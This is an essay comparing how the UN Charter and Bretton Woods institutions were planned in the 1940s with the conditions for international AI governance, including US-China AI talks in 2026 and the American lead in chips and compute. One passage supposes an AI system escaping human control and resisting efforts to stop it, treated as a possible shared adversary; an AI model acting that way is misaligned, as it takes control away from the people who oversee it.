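# The conditions behind 1940s planning of international institutions, and whether AI governance has them

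## What was planned during the war, and what the comparison with AI asks

Governments agreed the founding texts of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank between July 1944 and June 1945, before the Second World War ended. Officials, mostly American and British, had been drafting them for years. The United Nations was to keep the peace, with a Security Council of great powers at its centre. The IMF was to oversee a system of fixed exchange rates and lend to countries that could not pay for their imports, and the World Bank was to lend for reconstruction and development.

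This history now interests people who want international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). In a research note for Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Van der Merwe and Hadshar examine the UN Charter. They start from the common expectation that AI will at some point lead to an international agreement. That expectation raises the questions of how earlier agreements came about, and whether somebody could design institutions for AI before governments are ready for them, as the wartime planners did. The answer to the second question depends on why the wartime plans succeeded, and on how many of those reasons were peculiar to the 1940s.

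### From the first committee to the Charter

The US State Department began planning early, but sustained work started only after Pearl Harbor. On 27 December 1939, less than four months into the war in Europe and almost two years before the United States joined it, the department set up an Advisory Committee on Problems of Foreign Relations. The committee's name was vague enough not to alarm Congress, according to *Sumner Welles, Postwar Planning and the Quest for a New World Order*, O'Sullivan's thesis based on the department's records. The committee got little done in its first weeks. On 28 December 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a new set of planning committees, which Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, soon dominated.

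Two official histories, the United Nations' *Preparatory Years* and *The San Francisco Conference*, record most of the public steps:

- 14 August 1941, the Atlantic Charter: Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, issued a statement of common principles that mentioned, in passing, a future "permanent system of general security".
- 1 January 1942, the Declaration by United Nations: 26 states at war with the Axis endorsed those principles and promised not to make a separate peace, and 21 more joined them later.
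- 30 October 1943, the Moscow Declaration: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China (the Big Four) stated officially for the first time that they meant to found a general international organisation.
- 1 to 22 July 1944, Bretton Woods: 730 delegates from 44 nations, by the World Bank's count, met at a hotel in New Hampshire and agreed the charters of the IMF and the Bank.
- 21 August to 7 October 1944, Dumbarton Oaks: at a mansion in Washington the Americans and British negotiated first with the Soviets and then with the Chinese, and produced the draft from which the UN Charter grew.
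- 4 to 11 February 1945, Yalta: Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled how the Security Council would vote, the largest gap in that draft.
- 25 April to 26 June 1945, San Francisco: delegates of fifty nations debated the draft, amended it and signed the Charter.
- 24 October 1945, entry into force: the five permanent members of the Security Council and a majority of the other signatories had now ratified.

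The Bretton Woods agreements took effect on 27 December 1945, and the IMF began operations on 1 March 1947.

### Three meanings of success

People who call the 1940s plans a success may mean that governments adopted them, that the institutions lasted, or that the institutions did what their founders wanted. The plans do very well on adoption, well on durability, and unevenly on performance.

After the First World War, the US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and with it American membership of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. In July 1945 the Senate approved the UN Charter by 89 votes to 2, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the United Nations*. In *Dumbarton Oaks* (2024), an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, the historian Andrew Ehrhardt concludes that the Charter's basic structures and functions were virtually the same as those the Americans, British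 and Soviets had agreed the year before. Congress also approved membership of the IMF and the World Bank in July 1945, and 29 countries had signed the IMF's articles by the end of the year.

The plans were only partly adopted. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who led for Britain at Bretton Woods, wanted a global central bank above national governments, but he lost to Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury, who had designed a more modest fund. The Soviet Union took part in the conference but never joined the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Creation of the Bretton Woods System*. A planned International Trade Organization failed, mainly because of resistance in the US Congress.

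The Charter's durability is easier to judge than that of Bretton Woods. The United Nations had 193 member states in June 2025 (United Nations, 2025). Van der Merwe and Hadshar find only five amendments to the Charter, all made between 1965 and 1973 to make room for the new members that decolonisation had brought in. People disagree about what Bretton Woods was. Its fixed exchange rates ended in 1971, when President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, but the two organisations carried on. *What Is Bretton Woods?* (Hamilton, 2024) describes competing views of when the system existed. One early study concluded that it had ended by 1949, while a leading present-day scholar thinks it did not begin until the late 1950s. Others think it still exists, because they see its main effect as ratifying the dominance of the dollar.

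The record is weakest on performance. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the UN's history of preventing and resolving conflict "checkered at best", though it also credits the UN and its agencies with considerable success against smallpox, famine and child mortality. The founders expected member states to supply troops on request under a Military Staff Committee, but the committee was effectively defunct by 1948. American diplomatic historians nonetheless rank the creation of the UN second, and Bretton Woods seventh, among the best foreign policy decisions the United States has made. Those rankings measure the decisions' merit as American policy, not whether the institutions kept the peace or steadied the world economy.

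### Windows and advance drafting

A window here means a short period in which governments will adopt what they would normally refuse. Advance drafting means writing the text before governments are ready to adopt it, in the hope that a window will open. Roosevelt told Welles he wanted the planners to fill baskets with worked-out alternatives, so that when the time came he could "reach into a basket and fish out a number of solutions". Welles had his own reasons for drafting early. He thought one of President Wilson's worst mistakes in the previous war had been to let it end without firm agreements on the postwar order, and he expected Washington to gain leverage over its allies if it got its detailed proposals in first.

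In *Lessons from the Post-War Economic Order*, a United Nations University paper about climate policy, Franczak (2025) generalises this into advice to have concrete plans ready for when politics allows them. White and Keynes both had designs in hand before Bretton Woods. White's drew on a 1939–1940 plan for an Inter-American Bank and on a decade of American experience with stabilisation loans, mostly to Latin American countries, so officials had already tried parts of his design on a smaller scale.

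The case for advance drafting rests on two assumptions. The first is that governments will at some point become willing to act, which drafting alone cannot bring about. The second is that their willingness will end before officials could write a decent text from scratch. If it lasted three years, drafting could wait until it began. Franczak's own history includes a case that doesn't fit the second assumption well. The Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe, was a response to the coal shortages and hunger of the winter of 1946–1947. When Secretary of State George Marshall announced it in June 1947, he had no finished scheme and told the Europeans to draw one up. The programme was running in 1948. Governments therefore sometimes stay willing long enough for people to write a plan, at least when the plan is for one country to give money to others. Waiting to draft is probably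 riskier for an agreement under which rivals accept limits on themselves.

If governments refuse binding limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) today but become willing to accept them after a serious accident or a sudden jump in capability, someone would have to settle quickly who inspects what, who votes and who pays. Working through those questions beforehand would help. But ready drafts do not make governments want an agreement, and the governments of 1945 wanted one for reasons that may not recur. Franczak gives a similar warning about the Marshall Plan, which he thinks depended on structural conditions that no longer exist.

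### What the Forethought note found

Van der Merwe and Hadshar's note is the most direct attempt to study the Charter's history with AI in mind. They say that it rests on 20 hours of work, that no expert in the field has reviewed it, and that most of its information comes from two books, one by Stephen Schlesinger and one by Ehrhardt. Its conclusions, which they call tentative, are best treated as leads for further research.

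Van der Merwe and Hadshar's best-supported finding is that the Americans and British did most of the work on the UN Charter before the San Francisco conference. By the end of December 1943, an American draft already had the main parts of the eventual Charter: a small council with a veto for the Big Four, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court. American sources tend to describe the Charter as an American product. Van der Merwe and Hadshar accept Ehrhardt's argument that the British played a larger role than this suggests, and let Washington take the credit because that made it easier to win the American public's support.

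They also say that the other great powers contributed very little. Ehrhardt's essay in Engelsberg Ideas gives the Soviets a bigger role. They had fairly well-developed ideas and insisted that a permanent member should keep its veto even in a dispute it was party to. The British disagreed, and the quarrel at one point threatened to end the Dumbarton Oaks talks. Ehrhardt says China added nothing of substance to the final proposals.

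A second finding is that American domestic politics constrained the planners throughout. Ratification needed two thirds of the Senate, and the planners wanted to avoid repeating Wilson's defeat. Roosevelt and his successor, Harry Truman, gave senior Republicans major roles, and both houses of Congress passed resolutions in favour of an international body in the autumn of 1943. The State Department then ran its first large publicity campaign and sent out more than 1.25 million copies of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals. The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43% in December 1944 to 60% in March 1945. Some of that rise must be due to the news rather than the campaign, since the Yalta conference took place in between.

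Van der Merwe and Hadshar also give intellectuals and civil society groups a significant role in the drafting, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. The most influential people they name either worked inside a foreign ministry, like Leo Pasvolsky in Washington and Gladwyn Jebb in London, or had close ties to one, like the historian James Shotwell, whose study commission wrote a report that contributed to the American proposals. Groups that came to San Francisco from outside won three modest points: a mention of education, a commission on human rights, and a formal channel for non-governmental organisations to consult with the UN. They won nothing on security, the veto or the future of colonies. The State Department had chosen which groups to invite, and it left out both the isolationists and the advocates of world government.

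Finally, according to the note, some veto for the great powers was close to inevitable, but a permanent seat for France was not. Churchill wanted a second European power to balance American influence, and France had to be persuaded to accept the seat. It still holds the seat eighty years later. People drafting plans for AI institutions might conclude that a detail one leader happens to care about can become permanent.

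### Five conditions

Five conditions are usually credited with making the adoption of the international institutions planned in the 1940s possible or more likely. The Allies had a shared enemy and had promised in 1942 to fight it together to the end. The United States had far more economic and military power than any other state. The planners started early, so the American proposals had nearly five years of discussion behind them by the spring of 1944. The war had a clear end point, which officials could see approaching and treat as a deadline. Finally, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that the leading state had reasons to accept institutional limits on its own power in exchange for a lasting commitment from others.

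These conditions explain why the institutions were adopted better than they explain their survival or performance. They describe the world up to 1945, and several of them did not last. The shared enemy surrendered that year and the UN still exists, so something else must explain its survival. As for performance, the Security Council could act only if the wartime allies agreed, and the Cold War soon ended their agreement.

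Judging how much each condition mattered is harder. A condition was necessary if the plans would have failed without it, sufficient if it would have secured their adoption by itself, and helpful if it only improved the odds. The distinction matters for AI because the lack of a helpful condition makes an agreement less likely, while the lack of a necessary one rules it out.

A single success cannot show which conditions were necessary or sufficient. Five conditions, each either present or absent, give 32 possible combinations, and the 1940s show the outcome of only the one with all five present. That outcome is consistent with every condition being necessary, but also with two being enough and the other three happening to be present. Counting the UN and Bretton Woods as two successes adds little evidence, since largely the same governments adopted both during the same war. A condition was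 not necessary if governments adopted a comparable plan without it. Cases in which a condition was present and the plan failed would show that it was not sufficient, and the trade organisation may be such a case.

A further difficulty is that the five conditions may have mattered without any of them being necessary. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, for example, call the veto's existence "somewhat over-determined" because Congress demanded one for the United States, the Soviet Union would have needed one to match, and the Big Four could in any case block changes to their draft. If any one of those pressures would have been enough, none was necessary, but it would be odd to say that none mattered.

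A single case does allow a closer look at what a condition led particular officials to offer or accept that they would otherwise have refused. So there are three questions to ask about each of the five conditions: how did it work in the 1940s, does AI governance have it, and if not, what could replace it? A substitute need not resemble the original. For instance, a deadline could come from something other than the end of a war, provided that it put the same pressure on governments to settle.

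## A shared enemy

### Enemies, dangers and rivals

A shared enemy is an actor that intends to harm several governments, each of which expects to defeat it only with the others' help. From December 1941, Germany, Japan and their allies (the Axis) came close to being such an enemy for the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. Because an enemy has intentions, it can offer one member of a coalition separate terms, or attack a member that has lost its allies. This is why the signatories of the 1942 Declaration promised not to make a separate peace.

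A shared danger, such as an epidemic or climate change, threatens several governments without anybody intending the harm. Work against such a danger often protects everyone, including governments that contributed nothing, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others. An enemy discourages this more directly, because a country that lets others do the fighting may be invaded next, though several neutral countries got through the Second World War untouched.

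Rival states compete for something only one of them can have, such as the lead in a technology. Allies can also be rivals, as the Soviet Union and the Western powers were throughout the war. They stayed allied because each feared the Axis more than it feared the others. Whether AI governance has a similar basis for cooperation depends on whether the United States and China fear anything more than they fear each other.

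### What the Axis did for the planners

The war had largely settled who would belong to the new institutions, a question founders can easily quarrel over. Roosevelt used the name "United Nations" for the wartime coalition before it became the name of an organisation. Under Article 3 of the Charter, the original members were the states that took part in the San Francisco conference or had already signed the 1942 Declaration. The nations at Bretton Woods also belonged to this coalition or were associated with it.

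The coalition also excluded the states with the most reason to object. Germany, Japan and Italy had no say in the Charter, and Articles 53 and 107 exempt measures against wartime enemies from the usual restrictions. Japan joined the UN only in 1956, and the two German states in 1973. AI planners would not have this advantage, since the states whose capabilities worry people most would have to take part.

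Membership then became a reward for joining the war. At Yalta, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed that states outside the coalition could come to San Francisco if they declared war on "the common enemy" by 1 March 1945. Turkey, Egypt, Peru, Venezuela and several others did so in February. Hardly any of them went on to fight, so the deadline probably did little for the war effort, but it brought in signatories by threatening to exclude states that didn't act by a fixed, near date. The conference still admitted Argentina, which declared war on 27 March, over Soviet objections.

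The war against the Axis also gave the Big Four a reason to postpone their disputes. The United States and Britain needed the Soviet army to win in Europe, the United States wanted Soviet help against Japan afterwards, and the Soviet Union relied on American supplies. So the Dumbarton Oaks draft had nothing on colonies and left the voting rules for later. But the allies could not postpone the question of who governed Poland, and because they failed to agree on it, no Polish delegation came to San Francisco. The four powers also did not have quite the same enemies. The Soviet Union was neutral towards Japan until August 1945 and would not meet with the Chinese at Dumbarton Oaks, so the Americans and British held two rounds of talks there.

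Finally, the enemy weakened American isolationism. In August 1941 the House of Representatives extended conscription by 203 votes to 202. On 8 December, the day after Pearl Harbor, it voted for war with Japan by 388 to 1. Arthur Vandenberg, a leading isolationist in the Senate, later wrote that the attack had ended isolationism for any realist, and he was a delegate to the San Francisco conference that drafted the UN Charter.

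But a shared enemy was not enough. Americans had also fought Germany in 1917 and 1918, and the Senate still kept the United States out of the League of Nations. One difference is that the Senate first voted on the League in November 1919, a year after the fighting stopped, but voted on the UN Charter in July 1945, while American troops were still at war with Japan.

### After the surrender

The Big Four's cooperation weakened quickly once the Axis lost, as we would expect if fear of the Axis had held them together. Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, in the middle of the San Francisco conference, and within days Truman cut back supplies to the Soviet Union, though he soon reversed part of the cut. By early June the Soviet delegation was demanding a veto even over what the Security Council could discuss. The conference stalled until Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, persuaded Stalin to give way.

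Japan signed its surrender on 2 September 1945. A month later the Allies' foreign ministers ended a meeting in London without agreeing on a closing statement. The Soviet Union did not join the IMF by the December deadline for original members, and it cast its first veto in the Security Council in February 1946. Later that year it opposed the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. By the summer of 1948 it was blockading West Berlin.

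This sequence fits the claim but can't prove it. The quarrel over Poland began before the victory, and much else changed in the same months: Roosevelt died in April, the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August, and the Soviet army established itself in eastern Europe.

Arrangements that only had to be signed and ratified lasted, while those that depended on continued agreement among the great powers, such as the planned UN force, failed. The IMF operated without the Soviet Union from the start. So the shared enemy was probably necessary for a Charter that included the Soviet Union, but it is much less clear that it was necessary for Bretton Woods.

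### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Most frontier AI comes from American and Chinese companies, so anything that filled the role of the Axis would have to push those two governments to cooperate. They already had some common ground. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments made this public. Donald Trump and Xi then met three times between May and November 2026.

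The first meeting, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, was the first visit by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The two governments agreed there to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). The summit also produced a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says the board appears to leave AI, advanced chips and military technology "outside the room". Relations over AI were poor. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

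The talks began in September during consultations on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security.

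Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", promised the next exchange "by" November, and said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), kept the word "AI" and put the next round "in" November.

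Neither government has defined an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) could not establish what notifications each side would give the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* still found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

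The two sides also differed over what the talks were for. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Roytburg recounts, Xi stood next to Trump and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", while Beijing called it an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

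The accounts of the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, are harder to reconcile. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said beforehand he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

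The next day Bessent was more specific, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

China's account mentions neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure human control of AI, but it reports no remarks by Trump on AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. A session of the new dialogue was due that month, but neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's remarks afterwards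 mention it.

The evidence for the dialogue and the channel comes from statements by both governments, but the only source for the military agreement is one American official. A fourth meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Possible common enemies

Criminals and terrorists who use AI come closest to a shared enemy, because they have intentions and some would attack either country. Both governments acknowledge the problem. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), China's summary of the September talks said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that month that countries should begin with agreements all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

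An engineered epidemic would harm countries whether or not they had joined the agreement. Cybercrime is different, because a government can tolerate hackers who attack only foreigners.

A common enemy without a state can lead the great powers to agree on binding rules quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council, with China and Russia voting in favour, obliged every state to outlaw the financing of terrorism and deny terrorists a haven. But those rules did not require any great power to give up its own strength, and they did not end the rivalry between the powers. In AI, the same threat already adds to that rivalry. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after Shenzhen that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American companies to keep their lead.

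Accidents are a shared danger, and both governments take them seriously enough to want a channel for warnings about them. A state outside the channel would miss those warnings, but that is a mild penalty. The state would still benefit from everyone else's caution while developing AI faster itself.

Accidents do give rivals a reason to talk, because an accident in one country may look like an attack to the other. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The United States and the Soviet Union had no common enemy when they set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for incidents at sea in 1972. They did so because they feared each other. This is encouraging for the incident channel, but it doesn't extend to limits on what either side may build.

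An AI system that escaped human control and worked against people's efforts to stop it would be a real adversary. It is doubtful that Washington and Beijing both expect this to happen. Xi spoke of human control at both autumn meetings. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), though his Treasury secretary talks of keeping human judgment in command. "Human control" can also mean either stopping a system from acting against its makers or stopping an army from letting software decide whether to fire, so two governments can endorse the phrase and mean different things by it.

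Timing is another difficulty. Until such a system exists, the threat is only potential, and governments can doubt it or leave others to deal with it. Once it exists, they may have little time to organise. After Pearl Harbor, by contrast, the United States still had most of its strength and several years to use it. An escaped system would also threaten members and outsiders alike, so the threat alone gives no government a reason to fear being outside the agreement. The wartime allies could offer a newcomer protection and a seat. A coalition against dangerous AI would have to create a similar benefit that it could withhold from outsiders.

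Washington and Beijing could each rally other countries against the other as a shared enemy. In June Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A rival can certainly hold a coalition together, as when the United States and its European allies founded NATO in 1949 against their former Soviet partner. China has begun organising as well, though around access to AI and not openly against anyone. Roytburg reports that in July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Such blocs might write good rules for their own members, but they would not slow the race between the two leading states and might speed it up.

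### Whether a danger can do an enemy's work

The best argument that a shared danger can lead rivals to cooperate starts with the two governments' own talks. In 2026 they set up a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel while one was tightening chip controls and accusing the other of theft. Rivals have also cooperated extensively against a danger before. The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign against smallpox and donated vaccine, and the United States later contributed money and staff. The disease was gone by 1980, while the two countries still had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

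Free-riding should also be less of a problem with AI than with the climate, where each of nearly two hundred countries can tell itself that its own effort hardly counts. When two countries build most of the dangerous AI systems, neither can reasonably expect the other's caution to be enough.

The case against is that nothing agreed so far has required either side to give up anything it values. Fighting smallpox did not take away anyone's military advantage, but slowing frontier AI might. Even the former American officials whom Chow quotes recommended talks for the insight they would give Washington into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. There is suspicion on the other side too. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned the Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". An ally that held back in 1942 risked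 losing the war, whereas a government that holds back on AI today mostly worries about falling behind its rivals.

Whether a government races to build AI depends largely on what it expects to happen to the winner. Suppose its rival is holding back, and it values winning the race at 3, mutual restraint at 2 and losing control of AI at 0. If p is the chance that the winner loses control, racing is worth 3 × (1 − p), which is more than 2 whenever p is below one third. If the government values winning at 10 instead, racing is worth more than restraint whenever p is below 80%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a government can think losing control quite likely and still race.

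A government that would prefer mutual restraint must also trust that its rival is holding back. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). An official who thinks that will want strong verification before relying on Chinese restraint.

Shared danger is at best a partial substitute for a shared enemy. It can probably support warnings, exchanges about testing and perhaps a ban on uses that neither government wants, such as making biological weapons. But it does not determine who the founding members would be or reward countries for joining, and as of 2026 it has not led either government to set aside the larger quarrel. It might do so if both governments came to believe that even the winner of the AI race would lose control of the technology, because winning would then no longer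 be worth much.

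## American dominance

### Preponderance, leadership and monopoly

A danger gives countries little reason to join an agreement, because it threatens them whether or not they sign. A rich enough state can give them a reason by paying the countries that join and shutting out those that don't, and the United States was rich enough to do this in 1944 and 1945.

Preponderance means having far more economic and military power than any other state. A state leads by consent when other governments follow it because they expect to do better under its rules. A state can be preponderant without leading by consent. In 1945 the United States was far richer than the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders never accepted American leadership. Political scientists use "hegemony" for both preponderance and leadership by consent, so two people can disagree about American hegemony because one means resources and the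 other means consent.

A monopoly on one technology gives a state less bargaining power than overall dominance does. Only the United States had atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, yet it failed to get an agreement on controlling them in that time. Such a monopoly helps a state negotiate only with governments that want the technology and can't soon build it themselves.

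### The American economy at the end of the war

Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), puts American gold reserves at the end of the war at $20 billion, out of a world total of $33 billion. By his account, the United States also did more than half of the world's manufacturing and produced about a third of its goods of all kinds. Much of that lead existed because the war had ruined other economies. The economist Angus Maddison estimates that by 1950 the American share of world output was 27%, against nearly 10% for the Soviet Union and 6.5% for Britain. Governments therefore signed the UN Charter and the Bretton Woods agreements when the American lead was close to its peak.

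Britain, the other main author of the plans, could not pay for the war without American help. From March 1941 the United States supplied its allies through Lend-Lease, so they did not have to pay with dollars they lacked. About $30 billion of the roughly $50 billion in aid went to Britain and its empire. In return, Britain promised in February 1942 to work towards ending discrimination in trade, a promise aimed at the trade preferences within its empire.

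Truman stopped Lend-Lease in August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender. Keynes went to Washington hoping for a gift or an interest-free loan and came back with a $3.75 billion loan at 2% interest.

### What the lead made possible

The Americans could insist on their own text where it mattered most to them. Under Keynes's plan, countries short of money could have overdrawn by up to $26 billion in total. Nearly all of them wanted to buy American goods, so the United States might have had to supply as much as $23 billion worth on credit. White's plan limited the American commitment to about $2 billion. Under the final agreement, the United States contributed $2.75 billion of the IMF's $8.8 billion, which was much closer to White's figure.

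The United States could also pay much of the cost of the new institutions. It provided 31% of the IMF's planned resources and about 40% of the UN's first budget. Larger contributions to the IMF brought more votes, and changing its rules required four fifths of the votes, so the United States could block any change by itself.

Finally, governments that stayed out of the IMF risked losing access to loans. Only IMF members could join the World Bank, so a government hoping for reconstruction loans first had to accept the IMF's rules on exchange rates. American negotiators also tied Britain's loan to IMF membership, and Britain had nowhere else to get the dollars. Parliament approved both the loan and membership in December 1945, despite many complaints and only weeks before the deadline for joining as an original member.

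### What it could not do

The Soviet Union needed dollars less, and it did not join the IMF. The other delegations at Bretton Woods had tried hard to include it. They gave it the third-largest quota, $1.2 billion, and added a clause that let a country change its exchange rate freely if the change did not affect other members' trade, which suited an economy where the state did all the trading. The Soviet delegates signed the conference's Final Act, which recorded what the delegates had agreed but did not commit their governments to join, and the Soviet government let the December 1945 deadline for joining pass.

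Historians offer several reasons for the Soviet refusal to join the International Monetary Fund. Members had to report their gold holdings and output, which the Soviet Union kept secret. The United States had also not granted a large credit that Moscow had requested in January 1945, and relations were getting worse. George Kennan, then at the American embassy in Moscow, later recalled that the US Treasury's bewilderment at the refusal prompted his "long telegram" of February 1946, which shaped American policy towards the Soviet Union. American wealth was much less persuasive with the Soviet government, which had organised its economy to do without it, than with governments that depended on it.

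The IMF could function without the Soviet Union because exchange rates among market economies did not depend on the rouble, but an agreement to limit dangerous AI would need China's participation.

American accounts also tend to leave out how much the British contributed. Keynes lost the argument about the size of the fund, but he and his colleagues won provisions that let countries adjust their exchange rates when their economies were badly out of balance, keep controls on movements of capital, and ration what they bought from the United States if dollars ran short. White's and Keynes's teams settled most of this between themselves and published a joint statement in April 1944, before the 44 delegations met. Ehrhardt argues that the British also did more on the UN than they took credit for. The United States was the stronger party, but it worked with a British government that had its own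 experts and its own draft, and British agreement made the text easier for other countries to accept.

The United States could also get other countries to sign agreements more easily than it could make the rules work. The American loan required Britain to let holders of pounds exchange them for dollars. Britain did so in July 1947 but had to stop after five weeks because it was running out of dollars.

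Governments that had little say in the rules later resented them. In the 1970s, newly independent countries called for a New International Economic Order. According to Hamilton, a recent Chinese Communist Party report depicts Bretton Woods as imposed by a few powerful states. Hamilton finds this ironic because the main architects of Bretton Woods also believed that each country had the right to choose its own economic path.

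American dominance was not sufficient, because the United States already had the world's largest economy in 1919 and the League went ahead without it. Two political scientists give reasons to doubt that it was necessary. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a dominant state makes institutions easier to found, but that others can keep them going after its dominance fades. Duncan Snidal added in 1985 that a small group of states can sometimes do together what one dominant state would do alone. If Snidal is right, AI governance may need a few governments that can together write the rules, pay for them and exclude those who refuse, rather than one state as dominant as the United States was in 1945.

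### The American position in AI

The United States has the strongest position in AI of any country, but the size of its lead depends a lot on the measure. Its lead in computing power, or compute, looks overwhelming. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. Those figures are getting old, and Epoch thought its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. Epoch also counted machines by location, so a data centre in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company adds nothing to China's 15%.

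The American lead in models is smaller. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate compares released models, and companies in either country may have better ones they haven't released. China is especially strong in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million across 2026.

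The United States controls the supply of AI chips only together with its partners. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* treats these machines as a bottleneck for the whole industry. When Washington wanted to keep the best chipmaking tools out of China, it had to persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports too. China also has power over the supply of critical minerals, which it has used to retaliate in the tariff war that began in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

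American officials have used their control of chips mainly to slow China down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this to three ideas that spread through Washington policy circles: that human-level AI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. If you believe all three, denying chips to China is an obvious policy.

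The controls did not stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. A rule meant to narrow this gap took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

This is almost the reverse of how the United States used its wealth in 1945, when it offered dollars to countries that accepted the rules and offered the Soviet Union a place too. In principle, Washington could offer China chips in exchange for limits and inspections. But a government that thinks any Chinese progress is dangerous will not want to make that offer, and Beijing would have reason to doubt that the offer would last.

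American leverage over other countries depends on what they can get elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values access to American AI at 10. If it has no alternative, Washington can threaten it with a loss of 10. If it can download Chinese models and rent Chinese services that together are worth 8 to it, it would lose only 2. This is why a seven-month lead may give Washington little influence over a country that wants AI for schools and tax offices. The lead matters more to a country that wants to build frontier systems itself, because it needs huge numbers of advanced chips and China has few to spare.

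### When companies own the technology

In 1945 the American government owned the country's monetary gold, and Congress could commit $2.75 billion to the IMF with one law. The American Bankers Association opposed the IMF but had no way to withhold the money. In 1946 Congress went further with atomic energy, making the government the owner of all the country's fissile material.

Private companies own the most advanced AI models and most of the data centres, and they employ the people who know how to build both. To keep a promise about what Americans will build, the American government would have to pass laws or set licence conditions that bind those companies, then check whether they were complying. Foreign governments, knowing this, would have to judge whether an agreement signed by a president would survive Congress, the courts and the next election.

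Companies also have their own interests in what the government promises. In 2025 Trump dropped a ban on selling an Nvidia chip to China after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him in person, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it went without them. His lobbying helped to undo a policy that officials had spent years building.

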